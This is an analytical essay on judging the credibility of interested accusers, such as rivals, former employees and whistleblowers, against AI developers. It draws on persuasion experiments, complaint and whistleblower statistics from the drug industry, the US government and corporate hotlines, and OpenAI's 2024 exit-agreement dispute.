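*Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly, describes a study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. The chapter attributes this to trust, since people tend to believe a speaker who seems to have nothing to gain.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that listeners who know what pressures a speaker is under use that knowledge to work out why he takes his position. They have reason to suspect a slanted account when the pressures alone would explain what he says. If he says the opposite of what the pressures favour, the most likely remaining explanation is that the facts persuaded him.

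This roughly matches correct probabilistic reasoning about statements against interest. But the experiments measured how persuasive a speaker was, and a persuasive speaker can be wrong. The criminal may have known a lot about burglary but very little about which laws reduce it. Listeners also need to know the speaker's interests to make this inference, and those interests are unclear when, for example, an AI executive calls for regulation that might hurt smaller competitors more than his own company.

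### Sources who declare a conflict of interest

A common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let readers discount for it themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that people generally discount biased advice less than they should, even when they know about the conflict. They also showed that disclosure can make the advice more biased, because advisers feel they have given fair warning and expect listeners to discount what they say.

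Some made-up figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose the true danger of a model is 40 on a scale of 100. A critic with a hidden stake puts it at 50, and a trusting reader believes him, so the reader's estimate is 10 points too high. Now suppose the critic has to declare his stake. He expects readers to discount his claim, so he says 65. The reader subtracts only 10 and ends at 55, which is 15 points too high, so the disclosure has made the reader's estimate less accurate.

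The readers in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk would have allowed fully for the exaggeration. A later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), reports two studies of why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. It examines strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate a figure to offset the expected discount, and moral licensing, in which being honest about the conflict makes them feel freer to be biased.

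Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some studies found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but readers can assess the argument for themselves. It applies fairly well to critics of AI developers, many of whom sincerely believe what they say. A reader who hears that a critic works for a competitor may ask whether he is lying, decide that he isn't, and make no allowance for honest bias.

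An adviser's reputation may matter too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with reputations to consider told clients about the values of jars of coins, and stood to gain if the clients overvalued one particular jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An advocacy group that publishes a report every few months is in a somewhat similar position, because readers can look back at its earlier reports, whereas a former employee who makes only one public accusation has no such record to protect.

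### Alleged conflicts, errors and fraud

People discount too little when an adviser declares a conflict of interest, but they may react strongly when somebody else points one out. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared pointing out a conflict with other kinds of attack. They gave 439 American college students invented or obscure scientific claims, most of them about medicine, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each claim came from a named scientist with the title "Dr.".

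Every student rated six of the claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, with a different kind of criticism for each. The researchers added 12 filler claims to disguise the purpose of the study. Students used a six-point scale, from strongly favouring the claim to strongly opposing it, and the researchers told them to rate the truth of the claim, not the scientist. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table shows the average fall in support, in points on the scale, compared with the same claims alone.

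| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a specific flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
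| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Allegations of a flaw, of either kind of fraud and of a conflict of interest all had effects of about the same size, with no statistically significant differences among them in either group. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do more damage than criticism of the scientist alone. Neither attack on the scientist's competence had a reliable effect.

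The conflict and the fraud probably don't deserve the same discount. If a scientist invented a study's data, the study gives no support to its conclusion. If a company that sells the product paid him as a consultant, the study is weaker evidence but still some evidence. The participants discounted both equally, so they made either too much of the conflict or too little of the fraud, and the experiment can't show which.

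Pointing out who pays a safety researcher may discredit her as effectively as finding a mistake in her tests, and it takes much less effort. Developers can use this tactic against their critics, who can also use it against developers' own safety studies. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedicine of being rife with conflicts of interest.

The experiment was somewhat artificial, because participants knew nothing else about the claims and the scientists had no chance to reply. The allegations also differed in how well supported they were. In the foot powder example, investigators at the National Science Foundation made the charge of fraud, while the charge of sloppiness was only the opinion of other researchers, so the weak effect of sloppiness may be partly due to weaker evidence. Barnes and colleagues mention a study by Wolters and others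 in which a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. The participants were scientists, which may explain the difference, although they also answered a different kind of question.

### Used cars: motive and skill together

Many accusers have both a motive and relevant skill. A safety engineer at a rival developer, for example, has more reason than most people to find fault with a model and is better able to. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, studied how people handle this combination by asking 121 students at the University of Illinois to price imaginary used cars.

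For most cars, the students saw the "blue book" value, a standard price based on details such as model and mileage, and an estimate from someone who had inspected and driven the car for half an hour. This person was either a competent driver who had bought cars before, someone who had taken classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic, and was also either a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. The instructions explained that the buyer's friend might stress the car's bad points and the seller's friend its good ones. For some cars, the students saw two of these estimates and no blue book value. Each student judged 293 cars. Seventy students estimated the fair price, 26 the most a buyer should pay, and 25 the least a seller should accept.

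Birnbaum and Stegner compared three accounts of what people might do with an estimate from someone's friend:

- They might settle on a price without thinking about the friendship, then add or subtract a fixed amount. Bias would then have the same effect whether the friend was a mechanic or an ordinary driver.
- They might correct the friend's estimate before combining it with the other information. Since a mechanic's estimate counts for more, the correction to it would also count for more, and bias would have a larger effect when the friend was an expert.
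- They might treat the friendship as a separate piece of information that competes with the estimate. A mechanic's estimate would then crowd it out, and bias would have a smaller effect when the friend was an expert.

The students corrected the estimate for the source's bias before weighting it by expertise. Expertise increased the effect of bias in all three groups, and the pattern held for most individuals. Birnbaum and Stegner checked each of the 70 fair-price judges in four ways, and about two-thirds showed the predicted pattern on at least three of the checks. Only two judges responded less to bias when the source had more expertise.

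The model that fitted the students' answers is a weighted average:

*judged price = (w₀ × first impression + w₁ × blue book value + w₂ × corrected estimate) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)*

The *w*s are weights, which express how much each item counts. Birnbaum and Stegner set the weight of the blue book value at 1 and calculated the rest from the students' answers. A first impression, the price a student would presumably give with no information, had a weight of 0.08. In the fair-price group, students treated an estimate of $500 from the buyer's friend as if it were $538, because they expected him to underestimate. They treated the same figure from the seller's friend as if it were $459.

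With these numbers, the model predicts how people would judge the price of a car with a blue book value of $550 and an estimate of $500. If the estimate comes from an ordinary driver, the predicted price is about $537 when he is the buyer's friend and $503 when he is the seller's friend, a gap of $34. If it comes from an expert mechanic, the predicted prices are about $538 and $481, a gap of $57.

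This reasoning is sensible because the more a reader relies on someone's judgement, the more any bias in it will affect the reader's conclusions. The direction of an expert's bias therefore deserves more attention than that of a layperson's. For example, when a rival's engineer estimates how often a model's safeguards fail, readers should consider the direction of her bias more carefully than they would for a passer-by's guess.

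The students still gave biased experts substantial weight. In the fair-price group, a neutral mechanic had a weight of 4.33 and a mechanic who was somebody's friend had about 2.7. That is a reduction of more than a third, on top of the correction to his figure. The biased mechanic still counted for more than four times as much as a neutral driver with no special skill, who had a weight of only 0.62. A reader who treated accusers in the same way would give more weight to a competitor's engineer than to a disinterested stranger with no expertise.

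The side the students took also affected their judgement. Those advising a car's buyer gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, and those advising its seller gave more weight to the higher. The students only imagined these roles, which suggests that readers who merely sympathise with a company or its critics may also give more weight to claims that favour their side.

The experiment could not show whether the students corrected by the right amount, since an imaginary car has no true price. It also made the direction of each source's bias unusually obvious. And averaging several estimates makes sense for a quantity such as a price, but would be a mistake for the many allegations that are either true or false. In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, the engineer's word alone brought the reader's confidence to 86 per cent, and the dismissed manager's alone brought it to 50.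 If both made the accusation independently, Bayes' rule would give 96 per cent. A reader who averaged the two figures would end at 68, less convinced by two accusers than by the engineer alone.

In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tested directly whether people follow probability theory when they hear from an expert. They built a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain things affect one another, in which the force of an expert's opinion depends on both expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model.

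This finding is more encouraging than the work on disclosure, but the two are compatible, because a person can combine trust and expertise reasonably and still underestimate how much a conflict of interest distorts advice. Readers of an allegation about an AI developer usually have to guess how skilled and how honest the accuser is, and a wrong guess will lead them to a wrong conclusion even if they reason well from it.

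### One source that sounds like many

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people notice when several sources all got a claim from the same place. They ran five online experiments, each with 240 American adults split equally into three groups.

In the original version, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. Another group read the same five articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. The last group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

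Four articles with four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with a single optimistic article, and four articles with one expert raised it by 13. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants had noticed when the same expert was repeated, or at least could have, since most could later pick out the experts' names from a list. The result was the same among those who made no mistakes in picking out the names.

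The later experiments tested possible explanations. The table shows how much four supporting articles, essays or reports raised agreement compared with one.

| Version | Four different sources | One source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| Participants had to recall the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
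| Only participants who had said that different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Yousif and colleagues used the student essays to test whether repetition persuades people because they trust journalists to choose good experts. If four reporters independently pick the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask. Students citing a source for an essay are less able to judge it, and the essays all contained the same six facts, yet repetition was still almost as persuasive as real agreement. The researchers accept that this doesn't fully rule out the explanation, since participants may have thought that the students chose the most convincing source. Someone who believes several newspapers that quote one former employee could similarly argue that their editors may have checked him out separately. If they did, the repetition adds some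 evidence, though less than a second witness would.

In another version, before reading the articles, participants said whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16 per cent preferred a single source. Even those who had just chosen different sources were not significantly less impressed by repetition. But that group had only about 80 people across the two conditions, and the six-point gap might have been significant in a larger sample.

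The exception was the bear scenario, in which participants were barely more confident after four reports that all relied on one student's claimed sighting than after a single report. People seem to understand that repeating an eyewitness account does not add another eyewitness, but they have more trouble when the source is drawing a conclusion from data. If this carries over to AI developers, circular reporting will mislead people more about whether a company's models are dangerous or its safety culture is poor than about whether it skipped a test, which someone could witness directly.

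In a more recent study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading imitation social media posts. The people posting sometimes disagreed, sometimes agreed after using different sources, and sometimes agreed after using the same ones. Almost all participants moved towards the majority view. Most ignored whether the agreement was independent, while 23 per cent consistently gave more credit to independent agreement. The illusion is therefore common but not universal, and a group average can hide the minority who reason correctly.

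Some evidence suggests that better reporting can help. In Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, describes how her team reduced the effect by telling people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. "Four former employees say the company cancelled the test" leaves readers to assume four witnesses. A news story could similarly explain that one attended the meeting and the other three heard about it from her.

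### Grading the source and the claim separately

Military intelligence analysts face the same difficulties as these participants and have a formal procedure for handling them. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO uses, an analyst grades the source and the information in every report separately. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if the analyst cannot tell. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth cannot be judged. For example, a report graded B4 is a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source.

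Someone weighing allegations about an AI developer could likewise grade the source and the information separately. A dismissed manager who is suing his former employer might get a D. If he says the company cancelled a test, and its published schedule has a gap where the test should be, the information might still get a 2. Having to write down both grades makes it harder to move without noticing from "he has a grudge" to "it didn't happen".

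The system still requires judgement. Its single letter covers both honesty and competence, so a skilled engineer with a strong bias and an honest amateur might both receive a C. Birnbaum and Stegner's students treated such people very differently, correcting the expert's figure for its slant and giving the amateur's little weight. An analyst who assigns the number 1 because three newspapers carry the same former employee's story has made the same mistake as the readers of the articles about Japan, and anyone who sees only the grade can't detect it.

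## How often interested accusers prove right in other industries

The experiments show how much people discount an interested source, but not how much they should. One way to find out is to compare how often accusers with and without something to gain prove right, in fields where somebody rules on large numbers of complaints. Drug advertising, fraud against the US government and company hotlines all have records of such rulings.

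The share of complaints upheld, which is the obvious figure to compare across industries, depends on the rules for complaining as well as the accusers' honesty. In an invented example, rival companies want to make 100 accusations against one another, of which 30 are true. A tribunal that never makes mistakes rules on every complaint it receives. If complaining is free, it upholds 30 per cent. If the loser has to pay, the rivals might drop three of the true accusations and 56 of the false ones, which would raise the share upheld to 66 per cent. If they must also approach the accused company first, 15 of the true accusations might be settled by quietly putting things right, and the share would fall to 46 per cent.

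| Rules for complaining | True complaints | False complaints | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The loser pays | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| The loser pays and the parties must talk first | 12 | 14 | 46% |

The rivals have the same motives in every row, so a high rate may be due to good screening, and a low one may mean that the strongest complaints never reached a ruling.

### Competitors' complaints about drug advertising

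In Britain and Sweden the pharmaceutical industry polices its own advertising. Each country's trade association has a code of conduct and appoints a body to rule on complaints from anyone, including rival companies. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) collects the rulings of both systems from 2004 to 2012.

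A complaint succeeds if the body rules that the company broke the code, most often by making a misleading claim. In one British case, Takeda advertised that there were no long-term cardiovascular concerns about its diabetes drug Actos, without mentioning that the drug might bring on heart failure. Anyone could check that charge by comparing the advertisement with the drug's official product information. Charges about conversations are harder to prove because, as Zetterqvist and colleagues note, it can be difficult to confirm afterwards what a sales representative said to a doctor.

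Competitors face conditions that other complainants do not. They must first try to settle the matter with the company they accuse, except in cases such as a broken promise to comply with an earlier ruling. If they lose, they pay the administrative charge that the accused company would otherwise have paid, while doctors, patients and employees pay nothing. At the time of the study, the charge was about €3,600 for each disputed matter in Britain and between €4,500 and €15,800 for each case in Sweden.

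These sums are small for a drug company. All the charges in a year came to about 0.005 per cent of the industry's sales revenue in Britain and 0.014 per cent in Sweden. Complainants also have to confront the accused company first and risk losing in a published ruling, which may do more than the charge to discourage weak complaints.

Over the nine years, the British body received 933 complaints and found a breach in 597 cases, or 64 per cent. The Swedish body received 916 and found a breach in 536, or 59 per cent. Competitors made about a quarter of the complaints in each country. Zetterqvist and colleagues break down outcomes by complainant only for the breaches that the two bodies considered particularly serious, just under a fifth of the total. Dividing the number of serious breaches found from each group's complaints by the number of complaints the group made gives a rough comparison.

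In Britain, health professionals made 370 complaints, which led to 22 serious rulings, or about six per hundred. Other individuals, including members of the public and employees, made 192, which led to 21, or 11 per hundred. Competitors made 243, which led to at most about 23, or nine or ten per hundred. These figures are approximate because a few cases had several complainants and one case could produce more than one serious ruling.

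Another group of cases, formally brought by the British body's director, succeeded far more often, with 44 serious rulings from at most 119 complaints. Most had started with press criticism, a company's own admission or an alleged breach of an earlier promise. An admission is a statement against interest, and for a broken promise the body could compare the new advertisement with its own earlier ruling.

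In Sweden, competitors, the national medicines agency and a few other organisations made 384 complaints, which led to about 53 serious rulings, or 14 per hundred. The Swedish examiner, a doctor whose job includes checking advertisements, started 430 cases himself, which led to 44 serious rulings, or ten per hundred. Competitors made two-thirds of the complaints in the first group, but the medicines agency's complaints may have succeeded more often. The figures therefore only suggest that competitors' complaints were about as sound as the examiner's.

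### What gets through the filter

More recent British figures show how complaints from each kind of accuser fare at an earlier stage. At the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), a case manager first decides whether a complaint gives the company a case to answer. If it does, a panel then rules on it. The table uses the complaints against drug companies in PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*.

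| Who complained in 2025 | Complaints | Went forward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself, admitting a possible breach | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| A competitor | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| A health professional whose status the PMCPA verified | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Someone claiming to be a health professional | 74 | 46 | 62% |
| A member of the public | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| A current or former employee or contractor | 13 | 2 | 15% |
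| Others and unknown | 33 | 12 | 36% |

Apart from companies reporting themselves, competitors were proved right most often, despite having the clearest commercial motive, and members of the public, who seldom have one, were proved right much less often. This is probably because competitors employ people who know the code thoroughly, and have already argued the point with the other company before they complain. A member of the public may have noticed something real without knowing which rule applies or what evidence the case manager needs.

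The poor result for employees rests on only 13 complaints, and two years earlier 23 employee complaints had gone forward. Complaints are most often rejected at the start because they lack evidence or concern a subject the code doesn't cover. An employee may know what happened but be unable to send the documents without revealing who took them. Neither rejection at this stage nor going forward shows whether an accusation is true.

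The PMCPA does not publish the final success rate for each kind of complainant, and the overall rate depends heavily on which complaints are counted. In 2024 it received 195 complaints against drug companies, of which 119 went forward. The panel found at least one breach in 69, which is 58 per cent of the complaints that went forward but 35 per cent of all 195.

A complaint counts as successful if any part of it succeeds. The 119 cases contained 698 separate allegations, about six each, and the panel found a breach in 241 of them, or 35 per cent. If every case had contained six allegations, each with an independent 35 per cent chance of success, about 92 per cent of cases would have included a breach. Only 58 per cent did, so the successful allegations were probably concentrated in certain complaints. Someone who hears that a regulator upheld a complaint should still ask how much of it the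 regulator accepted.

The complainant has to prove a breach on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). A finding of no breach can therefore mean either that the company did nothing wrong or that the complainant could not prove the case.

The appeals test the accused companies' denials. For complaints received in 2024, companies appealed against 35 rulings and won on 18, so the denials they took to appeal held up about half the time. Complainants appealed against five and won on one. But the panel had made 1,000 rulings, and companies presumably appealed against those they thought weakest. An unsuccessful appeal also cost about €13,200 per matter when Zetterqvist and colleagues did their study. A denial to a newspaper costs nothing, so it deserves less credit than one a company takes to appeal.

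The panel may be lenient because the industry set up and pays for the system it belongs to. That matters less in disputes between competitors, where both sides belong to the industry, than in complaints from outsiders. Independent members must also outnumber industry members whenever the appeal board considers a case.

### Insiders who sue for a share of the money

American law offers some accusers a large financial reward. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who knows of fraud against the federal government can file a *qui tam* suit on its behalf. These accusers are often employees of the company they sue. After investigating, the government can join the suit or leave the accuser to continue alone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a successful accuser typically receives between 15 and 30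 per cent of the money recovered.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* give the amounts that settlements and judgments produced:

| Whistleblower suits | Since October 1986 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The government joined or otherwise pursued | $53.1 billion | $3.05 billion |
| The government declined | $7.9 billion | $2.29 billion |
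| Declined suits' share of the money | 13% | 43% |

The long-run figures suggest that the government's decision whether to join a suit is informative. The government may choose the suits with the best evidence, but it also has reason to choose those with the most money at stake, and its lawyers then improve the chances of the suits it joins. Officials may decline a suit because they have too few lawyers, so declining does not mean they thought the allegation was false.

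A few verdicts have a large effect on the 2025 figures, which appear to show that declined suits have become nearly as valuable as joined ones. *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, reports that about $2.8 billion of the year's health care total came from only three verdicts, all under appeal. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which is on the other side of the argument, acknowledges the same weakness. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments from which the government has not yet received anything, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The coalition champions whistleblower suits, so its caution about a record year goes slightly against its own interest.

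The government pays accusers out of the money it collects. In 2024, accusers in declined suits received awards worth 28 per cent of the settlements and judgments in those suits, but in 2025 they received only 2 per cent. The drop also suggests that the government has not yet collected most of the 2025 money, some of which may be lost on appeal.

The statistics also measure the money recovered, not the share of accusers who were right. Whistleblower suits since 1986 have produced $61 billion from 18,253 filings, an average of about $3.3 million each. The average would be the same if every suit had brought in $3.3 million or if one in ten had brought in $33 million and the rest nothing. Comparing a year's filings with that year's recoveries doesn't work either, because much of the money comes from suits filed earlier.

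A settlement is also weaker proof than a ruling. The Department of Justice notes that, unless it says otherwise, the claims it describes are allegations with no finding of liability. Because the law triples the damages, a company may settle a suit it had a fair chance of winning.

Still, suits brought by people with a financial stake account for 71 per cent of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act since 1986. An official who ignored everyone hoping for a reward would have missed most of these cases.

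### Being paid for being right

A reward that depends on proof can encourage true accusations without encouraging false ones. Suppose an insider expects a successful suit to recover $10 million, of which she would receive 20 per cent, or $2 million. Suing would cost her and her lawyer $200,000. If her claim is true and has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, it is worth $1 million on average, so she has good reason to sue. If it is false and has a 5 per cent chance, it is worth only $100,000, less than the cost of suing.

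The protection weakens if companies pay to settle false claims. If a false claim had a 15 per cent chance of ending in a $10 million settlement, it would be worth $300,000, and the insider could profit from bringing it. The protection also does little to prevent honest mistakes, since someone who wrongly believes she has a strong case will expect to win.

An accuser who must prove an accusation to profit from it is more credible than one who stands to gain the same amount just by being believed. A short seller, for example, borrows a company's shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If he publishes an accusation and the price falls, he can take his profit before any court or regulator has looked at the evidence, though laws against market manipulation and the wish to be believed next time may restrain him. A competitor who wins customers by alarming them can also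 profit without proving the accusation.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also pays accusers only if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They then receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. But tips are easy to send, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that two people sent roughly 12,000 of the approximately 27,000 tips received that year, after sending over 14,000 the year before.

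The SEC gave awards to 48 people in 2025, a number equal to less than 0.2 per cent of the 27,000 tips, or about 0.3 per cent if the two prolific senders are left out. Neither figure measures how often tips are true. Cases take time, so many awards must concern tips from earlier years. A true tip also earns nothing if the staff already knew about the matter, did not use the information or won penalties below the threshold. In one case the SEC found that a whistleblower had substantially advanced an investigation but gave no award because it had collected no money from the wrongdoers.

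The SEC refused awards to 275 people that year, but for similar reasons a refusal does not mean that the person's accusation was false. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. This penalty applies to award claims, so someone who never asks for an award can keep sending tips.

Taking part in the wrongdoing does not disqualify an accuser either. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them. Such accusers have an obvious reason to blame others, but they may also have seen more than anyone else.

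### Named and anonymous reports

Many employees report first to their own company, through a hotline or website. The largest collection of results comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to companies and so benefits if they look useful. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025. Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes that they come from 4,052 NAVEX customers that each received at least ten reports, so the sample leaves out companies with rarely used hotlines or another supplier.

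At the median company, investigators substantiated 50 per cent of reports from people who gave their names and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. The gap has been about that size since 2022. Filing a report is normally free, but employees who give their names may fear punishment.

NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. Its substantiation rate excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which probably inflates the rate for anonymous reports. If investigators close 30 of 100 anonymous reports for that reason and substantiate 24 of the other 70, the published rate is 34 per cent, although they substantiated only 24 per cent of the reports they received.

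The subject of a report also accounts for some of the gap. Investigators substantiated 74 per cent of reports about data privacy, and 8 per cent of all data privacy reports were anonymous. They substantiated 32 per cent of reports about discrimination, and 40 per cent of all discrimination reports were anonymous. If a company with these percentages received 100 reports on each subject, and substantiated named and anonymous reports on the same subject equally often, it would still substantiate 57 per cent of its named reports and 39 per cent of its anonymous ones. That 18-point gap would come entirely from the difference in subject.

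Web reports are another reason to doubt that anonymity itself makes allegations much less likely to be substantiated. At the median company, 71 per cent of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of telephone hotline reports, but investigators substantiated 39 per cent of web reports and 33 per cent of hotline reports. Writing may encourage people to give more detail, or the two channels may attract different complaints.

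Anonymity does matter when investigators cannot ask the accuser questions. NAVEX's systems let anonymous employees return to answer them, but at the median company employees did so for only 31 per cent of anonymous reports. At the PMCPA, 33 per cent of complaints against drug companies from people it could not contact went forward in 2025 (19 of 58), compared with 60 per cent of those from everyone else (81 of 134). An accuser who is anonymous to the public but known to a journalist or lawyer avoids much of this problem, because the journalist or lawyer can ask for dates and documents.

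The company judges these reports about itself, which may affect the results. Investigators substantiated only 16 per cent of complaints that a manager had punished someone for speaking up, but the figure alone doesn't show why. Employees may often be wrong, since someone who has complained may mistake an ordinary bad review for revenge. Retaliation is also hard to prove because it depends on the manager's reasons, and the company has an interest in not finding it.

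Results vary far more between companies than between named and anonymous reports. The middle half of companies had substantiation rates between 28 and 62 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent had rates between 8 and 83 per cent. Investigators at different companies probably use different standards or receive different kinds of complaint, since employees at some companies are unlikely to be ten times as truthful as those at others.

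### Why the rates do not transfer to AI developers

Accusations against AI developers often first appear in social media posts, interviews or news stories. A rival who posts one does not have to approach the developer first or pay if it is wrong, and no case manager checks whether there is a case to answer. The PMCPA's 58 per cent success rate is for complaints that were screened, which these posts are not. Even the 35 per cent rate for all complaints against drug companies comes from people who made the effort to write to a body that might investigate, so posts could be less reliable than that.

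Accusations against AI developers could also be more reliable, because nobody knows how often the developers do what they are accused of, and so nobody knows what prior probability to start from. The drug industry's codes date from 1958 in Britain and 1969 in Sweden, and decades of rulings have shown what counts as misleading. AI developers' safety frameworks are recent, each company writes its own, and few bodies rule on what they mean. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but that protection doesn't establish that they are right. The accusations that reach a court are probably not typical, since someone must have thought the evidence and potential damages justified the expense.

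Counting accusations is also misleading when they are easy to make, as the SEC's two prolific senders show. Four complainants accounted for 11 per cent of everything the PMCPA received in 2025. The SEC and the PMCPA can see when tips come from the same person, but someone reading hundreds of posts about an AI company may be unable to tell. A success rate per post would then mostly reflect how often the most persistent critics were right.

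The comparisons between accusers within one system are more useful than the rates themselves. In the British drug figures, competitors' complaints usually passed the filter despite the commercial rivalry, while complaints from disinterested members of the public failed when they lacked evidence. There is no obvious reason for AI to be different. But those competitors had put their case to the other company and risked having to pay a charge, so the comparison applies better to an AI company that makes a formal complaint than to one whose chief executive criticises a rival on a podcast.

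The drug records also show that an absence of accusers proves little. Nearly half of the Swedish cases began with the examiner's own checks rather than a complaint. The British body was also supposed to check advertisements routinely but started only two cases that way in nine years. Employees and former employees made 45 complaints in Britain and none in Sweden, and Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Britain keeps complainants' names confidential.

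The accused company's record also affects how credible an allegation is. Seven drug companies received 94 of the 211 serious rulings in the two countries. All seven were among the 17 largest in the world by sales, so they probably advertised more than most. But some kept breaking the rules after losing. Despite three successive rulings against it in Sweden, Bayer continued to claim that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, in terms that the official product information did not support. A fourth complaint about the same claim would have been credible even from a direct competitor.

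## Former employees' allegations and what became of them

Nobody has counted how often former employees of AI developers turn out to be right. A few well-known accusations were followed by documents, an admission or a court filing. These cases are not a fair sample, because accusations that collapse within a week, and true ones that the company settles in private, would seldom get further news coverage. But they do show what kind of evidence affected each dispute and how much of the accusation it addressed.

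### OpenAI's exit agreements

By May 2024 eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Outsiders wondered why so few former staff would talk about the company. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, reported a reason. She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing employees, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. She added, in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the share of ownership they had already earned. Piper thought it was probably worth millions of dollars for each person.

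At least one of the former employees Piper spoke to had declined to sign the agreement OpenAI first sent him, so he stood to gain if publicity made the company back down. His stake mattered little because the main evidence was the company's own documents rather than his memory of them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a public statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He conceded that earlier exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the clause and should have.

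Piper then published a second report that included documents. In two cases Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Hasnain quotes the report on a personal page and reproduces a sentence from a separation letter that required people to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed that letter. In a message to staff, he had acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 but said the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

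The documents establish that the clause existed, which Altman had already admitted, and that OpenAI used it to press people to sign. They do not show that OpenAI ever took anyone's equity. Altman denied that it had, but even if that is true, the agreements could silence people without the company carrying out the threat, so his denial does not answer the main complaint.

What Altman knew is harder to settle. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) described papers that Altman signed in April 2023 for the company that holds OpenAI's employee equity. The papers gave OpenAI wide power over that equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the signatures to suggest that he did know. But chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have prepared. Suppose 95 per cent of chief executives who knew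 about such a clause would have signed the papers, as would 80 per cent of those who did not know. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises an even chance that he knew to only 54 per cent. An email in which he discussed the clause would be far stronger evidence. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence of knowledge than Altman's because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence, though he too may have signed a standard form.

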